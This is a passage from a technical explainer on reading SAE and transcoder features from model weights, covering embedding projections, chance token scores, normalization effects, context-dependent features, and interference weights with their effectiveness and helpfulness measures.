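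GPT-2 and Gemma 2 tie their embeddings, and *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) reports that Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 do too. Many larger models don't, including DeepSeek-V3 and all sizes of OLMo 2. Qwen3 models tie their embeddings at up to 4 billion parameters but not at 8 billion or more, so readings from the smallest and largest Qwen3 models that Hanna and Ameisen traced should follow different patterns.

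That prediction is based on three models from two families. The Llama SAEs also differ from the Gemma ones in training method and have twice as many features per layer, so tying may not be the only cause of the contrast. Comparing models within the Qwen3 family would remove some of these differences, but model size would still vary.

### Features without a coherent list

A feature in the middle layers that fails the three tests may still have an identifiable function. Liu and Deng multiplied each decoder vector by the query and key weights of the next layer's attention heads and simulated how strongly each feature would attend to every other. They call a feature a query specialist if, in at least one head, its top ten targets receive over 95% of its attention. In Gemma 2 9B, 54% of features qualify, against about 10% in Llama. The simulation makes all the features in the dictionary compete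 for attention, although only a small fraction are active on any real text.

Removing these specialist features changed where the head attended. The median change in the attention pattern, measured by KL divergence, was 0.010 to 0.246, compared with at most 0.0017 for comparison features. In Gemma, the features with the strongest attention scores were less likely to be semantic. In Llama's early layers the relation reversed, and features that recognize input tokens could have higher attention scores than the others. A feature can therefore be meaningful even if its projection is incoherent, and a coherent projection doesn't show everything the feature does.

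### How many features respond to single tokens

A coherent list of tokens doesn't prove that a feature fires on them, so the other approach is to start from what features fire on. Two studies did this for the same published collection of SAEs on GPT-2 small, and their results differ by orders of magnitude.

In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) ran every token in the vocabulary through the model with only the beginning-of-text marker before it. In layer 8, 76% of features fired on at least one token. When they used these results to predict which tokens activate each feature, the top token matched for 39% of the features that fired (about 30% of all features in the layer), and at least one token matched for 66% (about 50% of all features).

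These runs include everything the first eight layers do to a lone token, so they can detect responses to single tokens that an embedding projection misses. They still miss features that need context. Dooms and Wilhelm found that a minority of layer-8 features did not respond to any of the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens, and that those features looked more semantically interesting.

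The researchers blame the training data for the large number of token features. Common tokens and short phrases occur millions of times more often than most others, and an SAE lowers its error most cheaply by memorizing them. To test this, they added a lookup table with one vector per token, $W_{\text{lookup}}(t)$:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}} + W_{\text{lookup}}(t)$$

Tokenized SAEs use a table to supply the typical activation for the current token, so their features only have to account for the rest. Fewer than 5% of these features responded strongly to any single token. The share of single-token features thus depends heavily on how researchers train the dictionary, even for the same model. It also depends on dictionary size, since each feature in a larger ordinary SAE responds to fewer tokens.

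Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, used a much stricter definition. They took each feature's 20 strongest activating tokens and applied three criteria:

- The gap between the highest activation and the second highest must be at least 30% of the highest. Activations of 20 and 12 give a gap of 40%.
- At least 60% of the 20 tokens must be forms of the same word.
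- The top token must be a complete word, which rules out pieces such as "kowski".

In GPT-2 small, 364 features passed, which Cho and colleagues report as 1.48%. That percentage divides the count from all 12 layers by the 24,576 features of a single layer. Out of all 294,912 features, the share is about 0.12%. The table shows how much the count depends on the definition.

| Definition of a token feature in GPT-2 small | Layers | Features | Share of the features examined |
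|---|---|---|---|
| Fires on at least one token run alone | 8 | – | 76% |
| Top token run alone correctly predicts the top activating token | 8 | – | about 30% |
| Gap 20%, same word 50%, fragments allowed | All 12 | 7,171 | 2.4% |
| Gap 30%, same word 60%, fragments allowed | All 12 | 4,227 | 1.4% |
| Gap 30%, same word 60%, complete words only | All 12 | 364 | 0.12% |
| Gap 40%, same word 70%, complete words only | All 12 | 148 | 0.05% |

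Just excluding word fragments cuts the count by a factor of nearly 12. Of the 364 features, 331 are in layer 0 and only one is in layer 8. But Dooms and Wilhelm labelled the first 21 features of layer 8 by hand and described nine as responding to a single token, such as "told" or "example".

The gap criterion may explain part of the discrepancy. For one feature in Cho and colleagues' examples, all of the top 20 tokens come from the word "follow". GPT-2 is unlikely to have 20 different tokens for "follow", so these are probably separate occurrences in text. If so, a feature that fires with the same strength every time its word appears has a gap of zero and fails the test, even though its activation depends entirely on the token.

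The top token of the unembedding projection matched the top activating token for 89% of the features that pass, compared with 12% of the others. This is the most favourable case for projections, because most of the features that pass come from layer 0 of a model with tied embeddings. The result shows that clear single-token features usually have clear projections, but it doesn't establish how often a clear projection belongs to a single-token feature.

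### Removing single-token features, layer by layer

To choose features for ablation, Cho and colleagues used a method that needs only weights, so that it would work across different SAEs. They compared each decoder vector with every token embedding and picked features whose closest token stood out most from the second closest. The cut-off was the 99th percentile in each layer, so the method can select at most about 1% of a layer's features, however many of them match a token. In Llama-3.1-8B, it found 2,872 features, about 60% of them in the first six of 32 layers, where Liu and Deng also found the most embedding-aligned features.

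The researchers checked this weight-based reading against real activations. All 2,872 features fired on their predicted token at least once in 4,096 sequences of 128 tokens. This is a weak test, since a feature needed to fire on that token only once in half a million tokens, and it doesn't show whether the predicted token is the feature's main trigger. The test also covered only the 0.27% of features with the clearest alignment.

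The team then removed each feature wherever it fired and measured the change in the model's next-token score for the predicted token. Compared with removing other features of similar strength, this lowered the score significantly in 178 of the 208 layers tested across five models. Like Liu and Deng's experiment, this one measures how much a feature promotes its own token in the model's output.

In the Gemma 2 models, the effect grows with depth. For Gemma 2 2B with Gemma Scope SAEs, the average drop was 0.020 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.262 in the last. In Gemma 2 9B, it was between 0.006 and 0.042 in layers 2 to 13 and between 0.22 and 0.62 in the last ten layers. Early removals instead changed what the logit lens showed in later layers. This total disturbance was 4 to 16 times larger for early layers than for late ones across the Gemma models and SAEs compared. Early features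 seem to pass a token's identity on to later computation, while late features seem to affect the prediction directly.

The Llama results don't follow this gradient. The average drop was largest in layer 1, at 1.83, and had shrunk to 0.11 by layer 30. Some of the early effect probably comes from the direction of the decoder vector alone. In layer 1, Cho and colleagues also removed the features closest in alignment that did not count as single-token features, and the score fell by 1.32 on average, compared with 1.91 for the single-token features in that test.

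The choice of SAE changes the results even for one model. On Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 1B, the researchers matched 627 pairs of features that stood for the same token in two SAE families, Gemma Scope and a community collection trained with a different sparsity rule. Removing the community features disturbed later layers considerably more than removing the Gemma Scope features. On Gemma 2 2B, the two families agreed on how many later layers a feature affected in 93% of pairs for mathematical and programming terms, but in only 29% for function words such as "the".

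## Why a projection names tokens that do not trigger the feature

Feature 8684 in the layer-20 transcoder of Gemma 2 2B (L20F8684) fires on forms of the word "all". When Golimblevskaia and colleagues computed its embedding projection, the top tokens were "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente". They ran these tokens through the model, and the feature fired on none of them.

In the attribution graph for "The team completed all", the embedding of "all" contributes most to the feature (8.91), followed by an earlier feature, L18F8684 (8.03). The two features share a number but belong to separate dictionaries. L18F8684 also responds to "all", and its embedding projection is accurate, with "All", "all" and "ALL" among the strongest tokens. The embedding of "all" contributes 60.67 to L18F8684 in this graph, about seven times as much as the next contributor.

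The graph and the projection seem to disagree about L20F8684. The embedding of "all" makes the largest contribution in the graph, but other tokens rank highest in the projection. Golimblevskaia and colleagues don't report the projection score of "all", so any reconciliation is inference. Much of the embedding's 8.91 may travel through attention heads that attend to the token's own position, which the graph includes and the projection leaves out. Or most of it may take the direct path, where "Penh" scores even higher. In either case, L18F8684 adds 8.03 when the token is "all" and presumably nothing when it is "Penh", so "Penh" would have to clear the threshold with much less additional input.

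A token that does not trigger a feature can still rank near the top of the feature's projection because the ranking omits other terms in the sum that determines the feature's activation, because some of the many tokens in a vocabulary score highly by chance, because the embedding matrix tends to raise the scores of certain tokens, or because the feature needs context. Researchers have observed omitted terms and context dependence in real features. The evidence for chance is a calculation, and the evidence for the embedding matrix comes from measurements of embeddings rather than projections. Nobody seems to have taken a sample of these spurious tokens and measured how many each cause accounts for.

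### The ranking covers one term of the sum

Suppose a feature fires when its input exceeds 10, and three tokens contribute to that input as follows.

| Token | Direct contribution | Through earlier features | Total | Activation | Rank in the projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 8 | 12 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 11 | −4 | 7 | 0 | 1 |

Only token A triggers the feature, and the projection ranks it last. Comparing the direct scores with the threshold would raise doubts about B, whose score of 6 is too low without other contributions. But it would also wrongly reject A, and it would not raise doubts about C. C's direct score clears the threshold, but C also activates an earlier feature with a negative virtual weight, which lowers its total by 4.

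In this respect "all" resembles token A. Golimblevskaia and colleagues describe two ways a token can activate a feature. L18F8684 responds to its token directly, whereas L20F8684 fires when it receives strong input from L18F8684. The contributions to L20F8684 fit this account only partly, because the embedding contributes slightly more than L18F8684 does. But the two contributions are so close that a ranking based on the embedding alone reflects at best about half of their combined contribution.

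How often a projection names tokens that do not trigger the feature probably depends on the layer. Later layers of GPT-2 small seem to get most of their information about a token from the first MLP layer. If that holds for single features too, the embedding's direct contribution is often a small part of a late feature's input, and ranking tokens by it ignores most of that input.

An attribution graph shows the problem directly because it gives the sizes of the contributions to a feature. For L18F8684, the embedding contributes 60.67 and the next largest contribution, from L0F1735, is 8.39, so other terms are unlikely to reorder the tokens. For L20F8684, the two largest contributions are almost equal. Without a graph, a researcher can look at the earlier features with the largest virtual weights. If their token lists are similar to one another but differ from the feature's own list, the feature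 probably gets its token information from them.

The strong weight-based connections of L20F8684 include L18F8684 and L16F4888, and both also appear in the graph. The connection from L0F1735 to L18F8684 also appears in both the weights and the graph. The graph covers only one text, though, and Golimblevskaia and colleagues say they can't guarantee that the same connections matter wherever "all" occurs. Large virtual weights can also mislead, because some reflect interference.

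### A large vocabulary produces high scores by chance

Even a direction unrelated to any token will have a highest-scoring token. That score depends on the size of the vocabulary.

WeightLens, the weight-based companion to CircuitLens, converts each token's score in a projection to a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which the score exceeds the feature's average. Tokens with z-scores above a cut-off become candidates, which WeightLens then checks by running the model. The cut-off is 4 for GPT-2 and 4.5 for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B.

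Suppose that the scores for an unrelated direction follow a Gaussian distribution. The expected number of tokens above a cut-off $c$ is then

$$N\cdot P(Z>c)$$

where $N$ is the size of the vocabulary and $Z$ is a standard Gaussian variable. For GPT-2 this is $50{,}257 \times 3.17\times10^{-5} \approx 1.6$, and for Gemma 2 it is $256{,}000 \times 3.40\times10^{-6} \approx 0.9$.

| Model | Vocabulary | Cut-off | Chance tokens per feature | Chance of at least one | Cut-off for one chance token per 20 features |
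|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 50,257 | 4 | 1.6 | 80% | 4.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 256,000 | 4.5 | 0.9 | 58% | 5.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 128,256 | 4.5 | 0.4 | 35% | 4.9 |

The fifth column is also calculated as if the scores were independent. Under these assumptions, the roughly 16,000 features in one layer's Gemma transcoder would produce about 14,000 chance candidates. The cut-offs are close to the highest score that chance typically produces, about 4.1 in GPT-2 and 4.5 in Gemma. A stricter cut-off would remove most of the chance tokens, but also real triggers with moderate scores.

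Chance may also explain why L18F8684 has a good projection and L20F8684 a bad one. Suppose that the direct contributions of unrelated tokens have a standard deviation of 2, in the units of the attribution graph. The highest of 256,000 such contributions would be about 9, enough to hide L20F8684's contribution of 8.91 but far below L18F8684's 60.67. The value of 2 is invented, and the graph's edges include paths through attention, so this shows only that chance could produce the difference.

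One way real scores differ from the Gaussian model is that related tokens have similar embeddings, so their scores rise and fall together. This correlation doesn't change the expected number of tokens above the cut-off, but it clusters them, so many features have none and some have a whole family of related tokens. A list of related words can therefore also arise by chance, although this is less likely than for a single token because there are fewer families than tokens.

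Embeddings also differ in length. A token whose embedding is twice as long has scores that vary twice as much from feature to feature, so it appears more often at both ends of the ranking. If 1% of GPT-2's tokens had embeddings twice as long as the others, the expected number of tokens above the cut-off would rise from 1.6 to about 12, and roughly nine in ten of them would come from that 1%.

Triggers may not stand out from these chance scores, particularly when a feature has many of them. Dooms and Wilhelm argue that an SAE gives each of the most common tokens its own feature, while less common tokens with similar meanings share one. In GPT-2 small, the cosine similarity between a random direction and a random embedding has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{768}\approx 0.036$, so the best chance match in the vocabulary is about 0.15. An encoder vector that points equally towards $k$ unrelated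 embeddings has a similarity of $1/\sqrt{k}$ with each. With 25 tokens that is 0.20, which is above the best chance match, but with 50 it is 0.14, and a typical trigger would rank below a token that matched by chance. Real triggers should score higher than this, because tokens that share a feature usually have related embeddings.

Activations also have to be compared with what chance would produce. Cho and colleagues calculated that if activations were random shares among 20 tokens, 1% of features would have a gap above 77% between their two highest activations. Chance can therefore easily produce the 30% gap they require of a single-token feature, so the test depends heavily on its other criteria.

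When a projection's top tokens arise by chance, they are typically unrelated and their scores decrease smoothly. In the Gaussian model, the highest score is on average only about a quarter of a standard deviation above the second-highest. A token that scores several standard deviations above the rest is unlikely to be there by chance, though other properties of its embedding may explain the high score even if the token does not trigger the feature.

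### Normalization and embedding length

The raw dot product scales with embedding length, but the model normalizes the residual stream before each MLP layer. Suppose token X has an embedding of length 10 and a cosine similarity of 0.3 with the encoder vector, and token Y has length 5 and similarity 0.5. Their raw scores are 3 and 2.5, so X ranks first. If the embedding were the only thing in the stream, normalization would bring both to the same length, and Y would rank first because its cosine similarity is higher.

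An embedding's length affects the divisor most near the start of the model, so cosine similarity is the more sensible score for features in the first layer. After many layers, the embedding is a small part of the stream and its length has little effect on the divisor, so the order of the raw projections is a better approximation. In the layers between, neither score is exact.

Embedding lengths vary systematically, at least in models with separate input and output embeddings. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) compared the embeddings of OLMo v1.7 7B with each token's count in the training data. The length of a token's input embedding correlated strongly with its count over ten orders of magnitude, and tokens absent from the data had embeddings close to zero. In such a model, a raw projection should favour common tokens regardless of the feature.

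Normalization also multiplies each coordinate by its own learned factor, which can reorder tokens even when they have equal length. For example, suppose an encoder vector $(1, 1)$ reads the stream after normalization, and the learned factors are 1 and 0.2. Token $(3, 1)$ has a raw score of 4 and token $(1, 4)$ a raw score of 5. With the factors included, the scores are 3.2 and 1.8, so the order reverses. Unlike the divisor, the learned factors are weights, so researchers can include them without running any text.

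Liu and Deng measured how much normalization changes the ranking of attention scores between SAE features, rather than of embedding projections. Across 128 heads in eight layers of Gemma 2 9B, they compared scores from individually normalized decoder vectors with scores from unnormalized ones. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores, averaged within each layer, was 0.90 to 0.985 for queries and 0.88 to 0.98 for keys. They didn't compare either set with scores under the normalization the model applies to a real text, which would require running the model.

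These correlations are weak evidence about the top of a list of tokens. If the top ten tokens in a ranking of 256,000 swapped places with ten from the middle, the rank correlation would fall by only about 0.0001. Normalization could therefore preserve the order of nearly the whole vocabulary and still produce a different set of top tokens.

A researcher can easily check whether a feature's top tokens depend mainly on embedding length by ranking the tokens by cosine similarity as well as by dot product. If the top of the list changes completely, the dot-product ranking depends more on the lengths of the embeddings than on their directions.

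### Directions that many embeddings share

Some embeddings also have a direction in common. Write the embedding of token $v$ as $a_v u + r_v$, where $u$ is the shared direction, $a_v$ is how much of it the token contains and $r_v$ is the rest. The token's score for feature $j$ is

$$a_v\,(e_j\cdot u) + e_j\cdot r_v$$

If every token contains the same amount of $u$, the first term shifts all scores equally, so the order of the tokens stays the same and z-scores remove the shift. If the amounts differ, tokens with more of $u$ score higher for every feature whose encoder vector has a positive component along $u$, whatever else the feature responds to.

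Rarely trained tokens are the best-documented example of such a group. Developers usually build a model's vocabulary from one collection of text and train the model on another, so some tokens hardly ever occur in training. GPT-2's vocabulary, for example, includes fragments of user names such as "TheNitrome". Land and Bartolo used embeddings to find candidates for such tokens. They then tested each candidate with repetitive prompts that would lead the model to produce a normal token, and counted the candidate as under-trained if its probability never reached 1%.

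This method relies on how training treats tokens that are never the correct prediction. Every training step changes all the output embeddings, and it pushes the vectors of these tokens away from the average output vector in much the same way. They end up pointing in a similar direction, which helps the model give them very low scores. When a model has a separate input matrix, the input vector of an unseen token changes only through weight decay, which shrinks weights towards zero, so the vector shrinks or stays at its small initial value.

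The checks support this account. In OLMo v1.7 7B, Land and Bartolo ran the prompts on 49,575 tokens and confirmed 191 as under-trained. They found 175 of these by testing only the 2% of tokens whose weights looked most suspicious.

This suggests that rare tokens should distort embedding projections mainly in models with tied embeddings, where rare tokens share a direction and can move up a ranking together. In an untied model such as Llama 3, their embeddings are close to zero, so their scores should be too. Nobody appears to have tested this prediction on feature projections.

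Land and Bartolo confirmed 3,161 under-trained tokens in the first-generation Gemma 2B, about 1.2% of its vocabulary, and 800 in the 7B version. Both models have tied embeddings, as Gemma 2 does. Suppose a feature's encoder vector leans towards the direction these 3,161 tokens share, enough to raise their scores by two standard deviations. If scores otherwise follow the Gaussian model, about 13 of these tokens would exceed WeightLens's cut-off of 4.5, compared with about one token by chance. Land and Bartolo confirmed only 49 under-trained tokens in GPT-2 Medium, so the effect should be much smaller there.

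Training may do little to stop an encoder vector from leaning this way. Land and Bartolo suggest that the residual stream contains a constant component that lets the model give rare tokens low scores. If so, the part of the encoder vector that points along this component adds nearly the same amount to the feature's input on every text, and the bias can cancel it. The feature would fire as before, but rare tokens would rank higher in its projection. This mechanism is plausible but has not been measured.

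"Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente" are each the last part of a familiar fixed name (Phnom Penh, Charles de Gaulle and Kaiser Permanente), so they are not junk tokens of this kind, though Golimblevskaia and colleagues call them essentially random. Finding all three at the top of one list may be a coincidence. Alternatively, tokens that nearly always follow one particular word may have unusual embeddings, and a tied matrix, which has to score them as next tokens, may push them to the extremes of many projections.

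Counting how many features' top-ten lists include "Penh" could show why it appears in the list for L20F8684. A Gemma transcoder layer has about 16,000 features, so its top-ten lists have about 160,000 places for 256,000 tokens, an average of 0.6 places per token. If "Penh" appears in hundreds of lists for unrelated features, the cause is its embedding. If it appears in one or two, the cause is probably chance. Golimblevskaia and colleagues have published their weight-based analyses for every feature, so the data for this count should be available.

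### Features that need context

Some features don't fire on any token alone. Suppose a feature fires when its input exceeds 10, "bank" contributes 4, and an earlier "river" contributes 7 through an attention head. The feature fires on "bank" near "river", with an activation of 1, but not on "bank" alone. If "bank" tops the projection, it is part of what the feature needs to fire, but a test that runs each token in isolation would reject it.

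For other features, the current token may hardly matter. L12F619 fires on references to things the text has already mentioned, so almost any noun can trigger it. Its encoder vector has to detect what attention heads write to the residual stream, which need not resemble any token's embedding. A list of tokens for such a feature would probably contain tokens that score highly by chance or because the embedding matrix tends to give them high scores.

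Researchers have counted context-dependent features in several dictionaries, but they did not count spurious tokens. Dooms and Wilhelm could not activate 24% of layer-8 features in GPT-2 small with any single token, so no token in those features' projections triggers them on its own. Dunefsky and colleagues found that 35 of the 41 features they could interpret depended on context, but this is weaker evidence because such features may still favour certain tokens.

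Golimblevskaia and colleagues find context dependence especially common in the middle of Gemma 2 2B, where most features in layer 12 respond to very specific patterns in context. Features that respond to single tokens become scarcer in the middle layers of Gemma and Llama, but not in GPT-2. The researchers suggest that the likely reason is rotary position embedding (RoPE), which Gemma and Llama use to encode token positions in attention, because it introduces further non-linearities.

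That explanation is incomplete. RoPE rotates a head's query and key vectors by an angle that depends on position, which affects where the head attends. It doesn't change the direct path from an embedding to a feature or what a head carries from the position it attends to. The three models also differ in depth, vocabulary and training data, and their transcoders come from different teams. Showing that RoPE is responsible would require an experiment that changes only the position method.

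Activations reveal context dependence more reliably than weights do. If a token appears in many texts and the feature fires on it in only a few, something other than the token determines whether the feature fires. In an attribution graph, such a feature gets much of its input from earlier positions. In the weights, the only hint is that no token comes close to the feature's threshold, either directly or through the first-layer features that the token activates.

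## Connections that exist in the weights but do no work

A researcher who doubts a feature's token list can instead read the lists of the earlier features that connect to it most strongly, but chance can distort this ranking too. When many thousands of features share a few thousand dimensions, almost no virtual weight (the dot product of one feature's decoder vector and another's encoder vector) is exactly zero. Two features can both be easy to interpret and still have a large virtual weight between them that never affects the model's output, or that makes its predictions slightly worse. Researchers call such connections interference weights.

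### Chance overlaps in 2,304 dimensions

The residual stream of Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions. The cosine similarity of two random directions in that space averages zero, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{2304} = 1/48 \approx 0.021$. That is a tiny overlap, but a feature in layer 20 has about 330,000 earlier transcoder features to overlap with (20 layers of 16,384). If all of them were unrelated to it, chance alone would produce the following numbers:

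| Cosine similarity of at least | Unrelated earlier features expected |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2,700 |
| 0.07 | 130 |
| 0.09 | 2.6 |
| 0.10 | 0.3 |

A genuine connection with a similarity of 0.15 would rank first. One with a similarity of 0.07 would rank about 130th, behind unrelated features. Making the dictionary 15 times larger would raise the highest similarity expected by chance only from about 0.096 to 0.107, but it would put nearly 2,000 unrelated features above the connection at 0.07.

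Real encoder and decoder vectors are not random, and the virtual weight also depends on their lengths. Training pushes some pairs apart, but it puts little pressure on pairs of features that never occur together, because their overlap rarely does harm.

### A toy model with known connections

Nobody knows in advance which connections in a trained language model are real. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) therefore start from a network whose correct connections are known. They describe the work as an informal note and ask readers to treat its claims with low confidence.

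The network is the one that Elhage, Hume and colleagues used to study superposition. It compresses a list of feature values $x$ into fewer dimensions and then recovers them:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b) = \text{ReLU}(W^{\top}W x + b)$$

In the main experiment, 100 features share 20 dimensions, and each feature is active 2% of the time. The matrix $U = W^{\top}W$ holds the virtual weight from every input feature to every output feature. The network's task is to return each feature unchanged, so the 100 weights that connect a feature to itself are useful and the other 9,900 are not.

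Those 9,900 weights can't all be small. If every feature's vector has length 1, the squared entries of a matrix that passes through 20 dimensions must sum to at least $100^2/20 = 500$. The useful weights contribute 100, so the other 9,900 must contribute at least 400, which gives them a root-mean-square size of at least 0.20.

In a smaller example, five features are represented in two dimensions as the points of a regular pentagon. Each feature has a virtual weight of 1 to itself, 0.31 to its two neighbours and $-0.81$ to the two features opposite. If only feature A is active, at strength 1, its neighbours receive 0.31. A bias of $-0.31$ reduces their output to zero, but it also lowers A's output to 0.69. The opposite features receive $-0.81$, which the ReLU turns into zero. These negative weights are almost as large in magnitude as the weights of 1, but they cause no error until A and an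 opposite feature are active together. If both have strength 1, each gets a total input of $1 - 0.81 - 0.31 = -0.12$, so the ReLU outputs zero for both.

Olah and colleagues consider two ways to define interference weights. The first defines interference as the difference between the virtual weights and the ideal weights the network would have if it did not need to compress them into fewer dimensions. The second removes one virtual weight at a time and counts it as real if the loss, the network's average error, rises noticeably.

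They also trained the network twice from different random starting points. The useful weights were clearly positive in both runs, while the interference weights in one run were unrelated to those in the other. Bricken and colleagues had seen a similar pattern when comparing features from two language models, which suggests that real models also have interference weights.

In this toy model, large positive weights are real and small ones are mostly noise, so a simple cut-off would separate them. The base64 feature of Bricken and colleagues is harder, because its real and interference weights overlap in size. To imitate this overlap, Olah and colleagues replaced the identity with a random matrix $A$ and trained a network to compute $y = \text{ReLU}(Ax + v)$ for 128 features through a 16-dimensional bottleneck. Only about 200 of the 16,384 entries in $A$ are nonzero, so about 1% of the virtual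 weights correspond to a connection in the intended computation. This setup reproduced the overlap, but some of the properties they wanted disappeared when they trained the network to convergence.

In another variation, the network had two sets of 100 features, and only one set was active at a time. Weights between the sets varied more than weights within a set, and some were very large and negative. The most extreme virtual weights can therefore connect features that never occur together in real data.

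Both definitions take too much compute for a large model, because the number of feature pairs grows with the square of the dictionary's size. Ten million features have $10^{14}$ ordered pairs. The team therefore tested four signals that take less compute against the loss-based definition: the size of the weight, its average effect, its average effect weighted towards strong activations of the target, and how often it has any effect. The signals looked much more promising when scored by how much the selected weights reduce the loss than when scored by how many real weights they find, because missing a real weight that hardly affects the loss barely lowers the first score.

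### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, repeated the loss measurement on a one-layer transformer trained on English text and code. The model has 256 dimensions, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and no normalization, so each path through it is a fixed product of matrices. They replaced its MLP layer with a transcoder of 4,096 features (plus an error term) and wrote out every virtual weight between tokens, positions, features and next-token scores. This gave 331 million virtual weights, over 100 times the model's 2.9 million parameters.

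In the main example, the model has to predict "E" after "IN" in the word ACETYLCHOLINE. The largest virtual weight directly from "IN" to a next-token score promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. The model still predicts "E" because the input token, the attention heads and the MLP layer each give the highest score to a different wrong token, but all give "E" a fairly high score.

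To sort weights like this one, Turner and colleagues defined two quantities.

Effectiveness measures how much a weight changes the model's predictions, whether for better or worse. It estimates the KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, between the output with the weight and the output without it. For a weight $w$ from a source to the score of token $j$, the estimate is

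$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,w^2\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\bigr]$$

where $s$ is the activation of the source, $p_j$ is the probability the model gives to token $j$, and the average runs over about 537 million tokens of text. Suppose "IN" has a weight of 4 to "utions" and 1 to "E", and that after "IN" the model gives "utions" a probability of 0.00001 and "E" a probability of 0.2. Whenever "IN" appears, the first weight contributes $\frac12 \times 16 \times 0.00001 = 0.00008$ and the second $\frac12 \times 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.08$. The weight to "E" is a quarter of the size and 1,000 times as effective. (The numbers are invented, but in the real model the weight to "utions" is also about 1,000 times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN".)

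Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when the researchers remove the weight. For a weight to a token's score, the change on a single prediction is

$$\log\bigl(1-p_j(1-e^{-sw})\bigr) + sw\cdot[\text{1 if } j \text{ is the correct next token, else } 0]$$

"utions" is never the correct token after "IN", so the second term is always zero. The first term is negative for any positive weight, so removing this weight can only lower the loss. But with the invented numbers, removing the weight to "E" raises the loss by 0.86 where "E" is correct and lowers it by 0.14 where "E" is incorrect. Most weights likewise help on some tokens and hurt on others, so estimating whether one helps overall takes a lot of text. Turner and colleagues used a billion tokens and measured a random sample of 7,765 weights.

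### What size reveals about importance

The size of a weight from "IN" to a next token is only weakly related to how helpful the weight is. The median weight is about a third of the largest, but the median effectiveness is about 1/10,000 of the highest. Sorting by effectiveness removes "utions" from the top and puts "E" second, behind "T", which follows "IN" more often.

The raw weights of other features are less misleading, or misleading in a different way. The largest weights of a feature for Chinese text promote the Chinese full stop and fragments of Chinese characters. These weights are helpful, and sorting by effectiveness hardly changes the list. A feature for the ends of French and other European words has Arabic-script tokens at the top of its raw list. Sorting by effectiveness moves them down but leaves some harmful weights among the helpful ones.

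Turner and colleagues compared effectiveness with helpfulness for 1,111 weights across the model. The least effective weights neither helped nor hurt, and moderately effective ones included both helpful and harmful weights. The most effective weights were all helpful, and in each group of connections the most effective weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Effectiveness therefore identifies the most important connections well, but it doesn't reliably separate signal from noise among the rest.

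A virtual weight's effectiveness is a much better guide than its size to whether the model can do without it. Removing the least effective 70% of the virtual weights raised the test loss by only 0.01 from 3.38, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. Removing the same share of weights by size, smallest first, raised the loss far more at every level tested, so the model needs some small weights and can do without many large ones.

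### A feature that detects newlines by excluding spaces

In this model, the weights from tokens to a transcoder feature are the feature's embedding projection. One of the paper's examples is a feature that fires strongly only on newlines, mostly in blocks of code that declare variables. Yet the newline's score is just one of many weak positive scores, and the largest positive scores belong to positions in the text rather than to tokens. The position scores are also misleading, because positions affect the feature through attention as well as directly, and the two effects nearly cancel.

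Spaces and other non-newline whitespace tokens have the largest negative scores. In code, attention heads send the feature about the same input at newlines and at other whitespace tokens. The negative scores offset this input at the other whitespace tokens, so the feature activates only at newlines. For example, if the threshold is 10 and attention supplies 11 at both a newline and a space, scores of 0.2 for the newline and $-4$ for the space give totals of 11.2 and 7, so only the newline activates the feature.

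The feature distinguishes the newline from similar tokens partly by having those tokens inhibit it. A list of top tokens would never show this, because the inhibiting tokens are at the bottom of the ranking, where few researchers look. Interference weights also hide the useful weights in the list, but removing them would not make the newline's score large. To find the inhibition, Turner and colleagues had to include it in their measure of effectiveness. They subtract each token's contribution from the feature's input and check whether the feature switches on or off as a result.

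### Why the remaining connections are still hard to read

After this filtering, too many connections remain for anyone to read. In the random sample, 47.6% of the virtual weights had positive helpfulness. Even counting only those with a statistically clear benefit, there are tens of millions, in a model with 2.9 million parameters.

Some of these benefits are very small. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.4% of the weights would preserve 90% of the total helpfulness in the sample, while preserving 99% would take 13.6% of the weights. Even 2.4% is about 8 million connections, almost three times the number of parameters in the original model. That figure also comes from adding up the effects of removing weights one at a time, which may not match the effect of removing them together.

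The total harm from the harmful weights in the sample is only about a thirteenth of the total benefit from the helpful ones. In this model, interference only slightly worsens the predictions and mainly makes the weights harder to read.

The researchers suspect that the features themselves are the problem and that a better scoring method would make little difference. The same computation can need many connections between one set of features and few between another. For example, if the model treats all word endings alike, a single feature for word endings could replace thousands of connections from individual tokens. Some of their transcoder's features are also polysemantic, and the four attention heads probably are too. Whether a better set of features exists for this model is unknown.

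### Reweighting by what occurs together

Measuring effectiveness for all kinds of connections is not practical in large models, so researchers need a substitute that takes less compute. Ameisen and colleagues had already listed the strongest virtual weights of a feature that makes their 18-layer model name a game, and found that many of the connected features had no clear relation to games.

They then took 1,000 features that were active on addition prompts and checked about 150 million tokens to see which of their connections ever joined two features active at the same time. Even among positive weights beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant share never did. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because some of those pairs may be active together in text outside the sample. Still, it is a reason for caution about methods such as WeightLens that trust a connection because it is unusually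 strong.

The remedy proposed by Ameisen and colleagues multiplies each virtual weight by a measure of how often the two features are active together. If $a_i$ is the activation of the earlier feature, $a_j$ that of the later one and $V_{ij}$ their virtual weight, the target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA) is

$$V_{ij}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_j a_i]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\;V_{ij}$$

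The fraction is the earlier feature's average activation over the texts where the later feature fires, weighted by how strongly the later feature fires. A simpler version, expected residual attribution, gives all of those texts equal weight. The researchers preferred the weighted version, TWERA, because weak activations often come from unrelated kinds of text.

Three invented earlier features show what the calculation does to a ranking:

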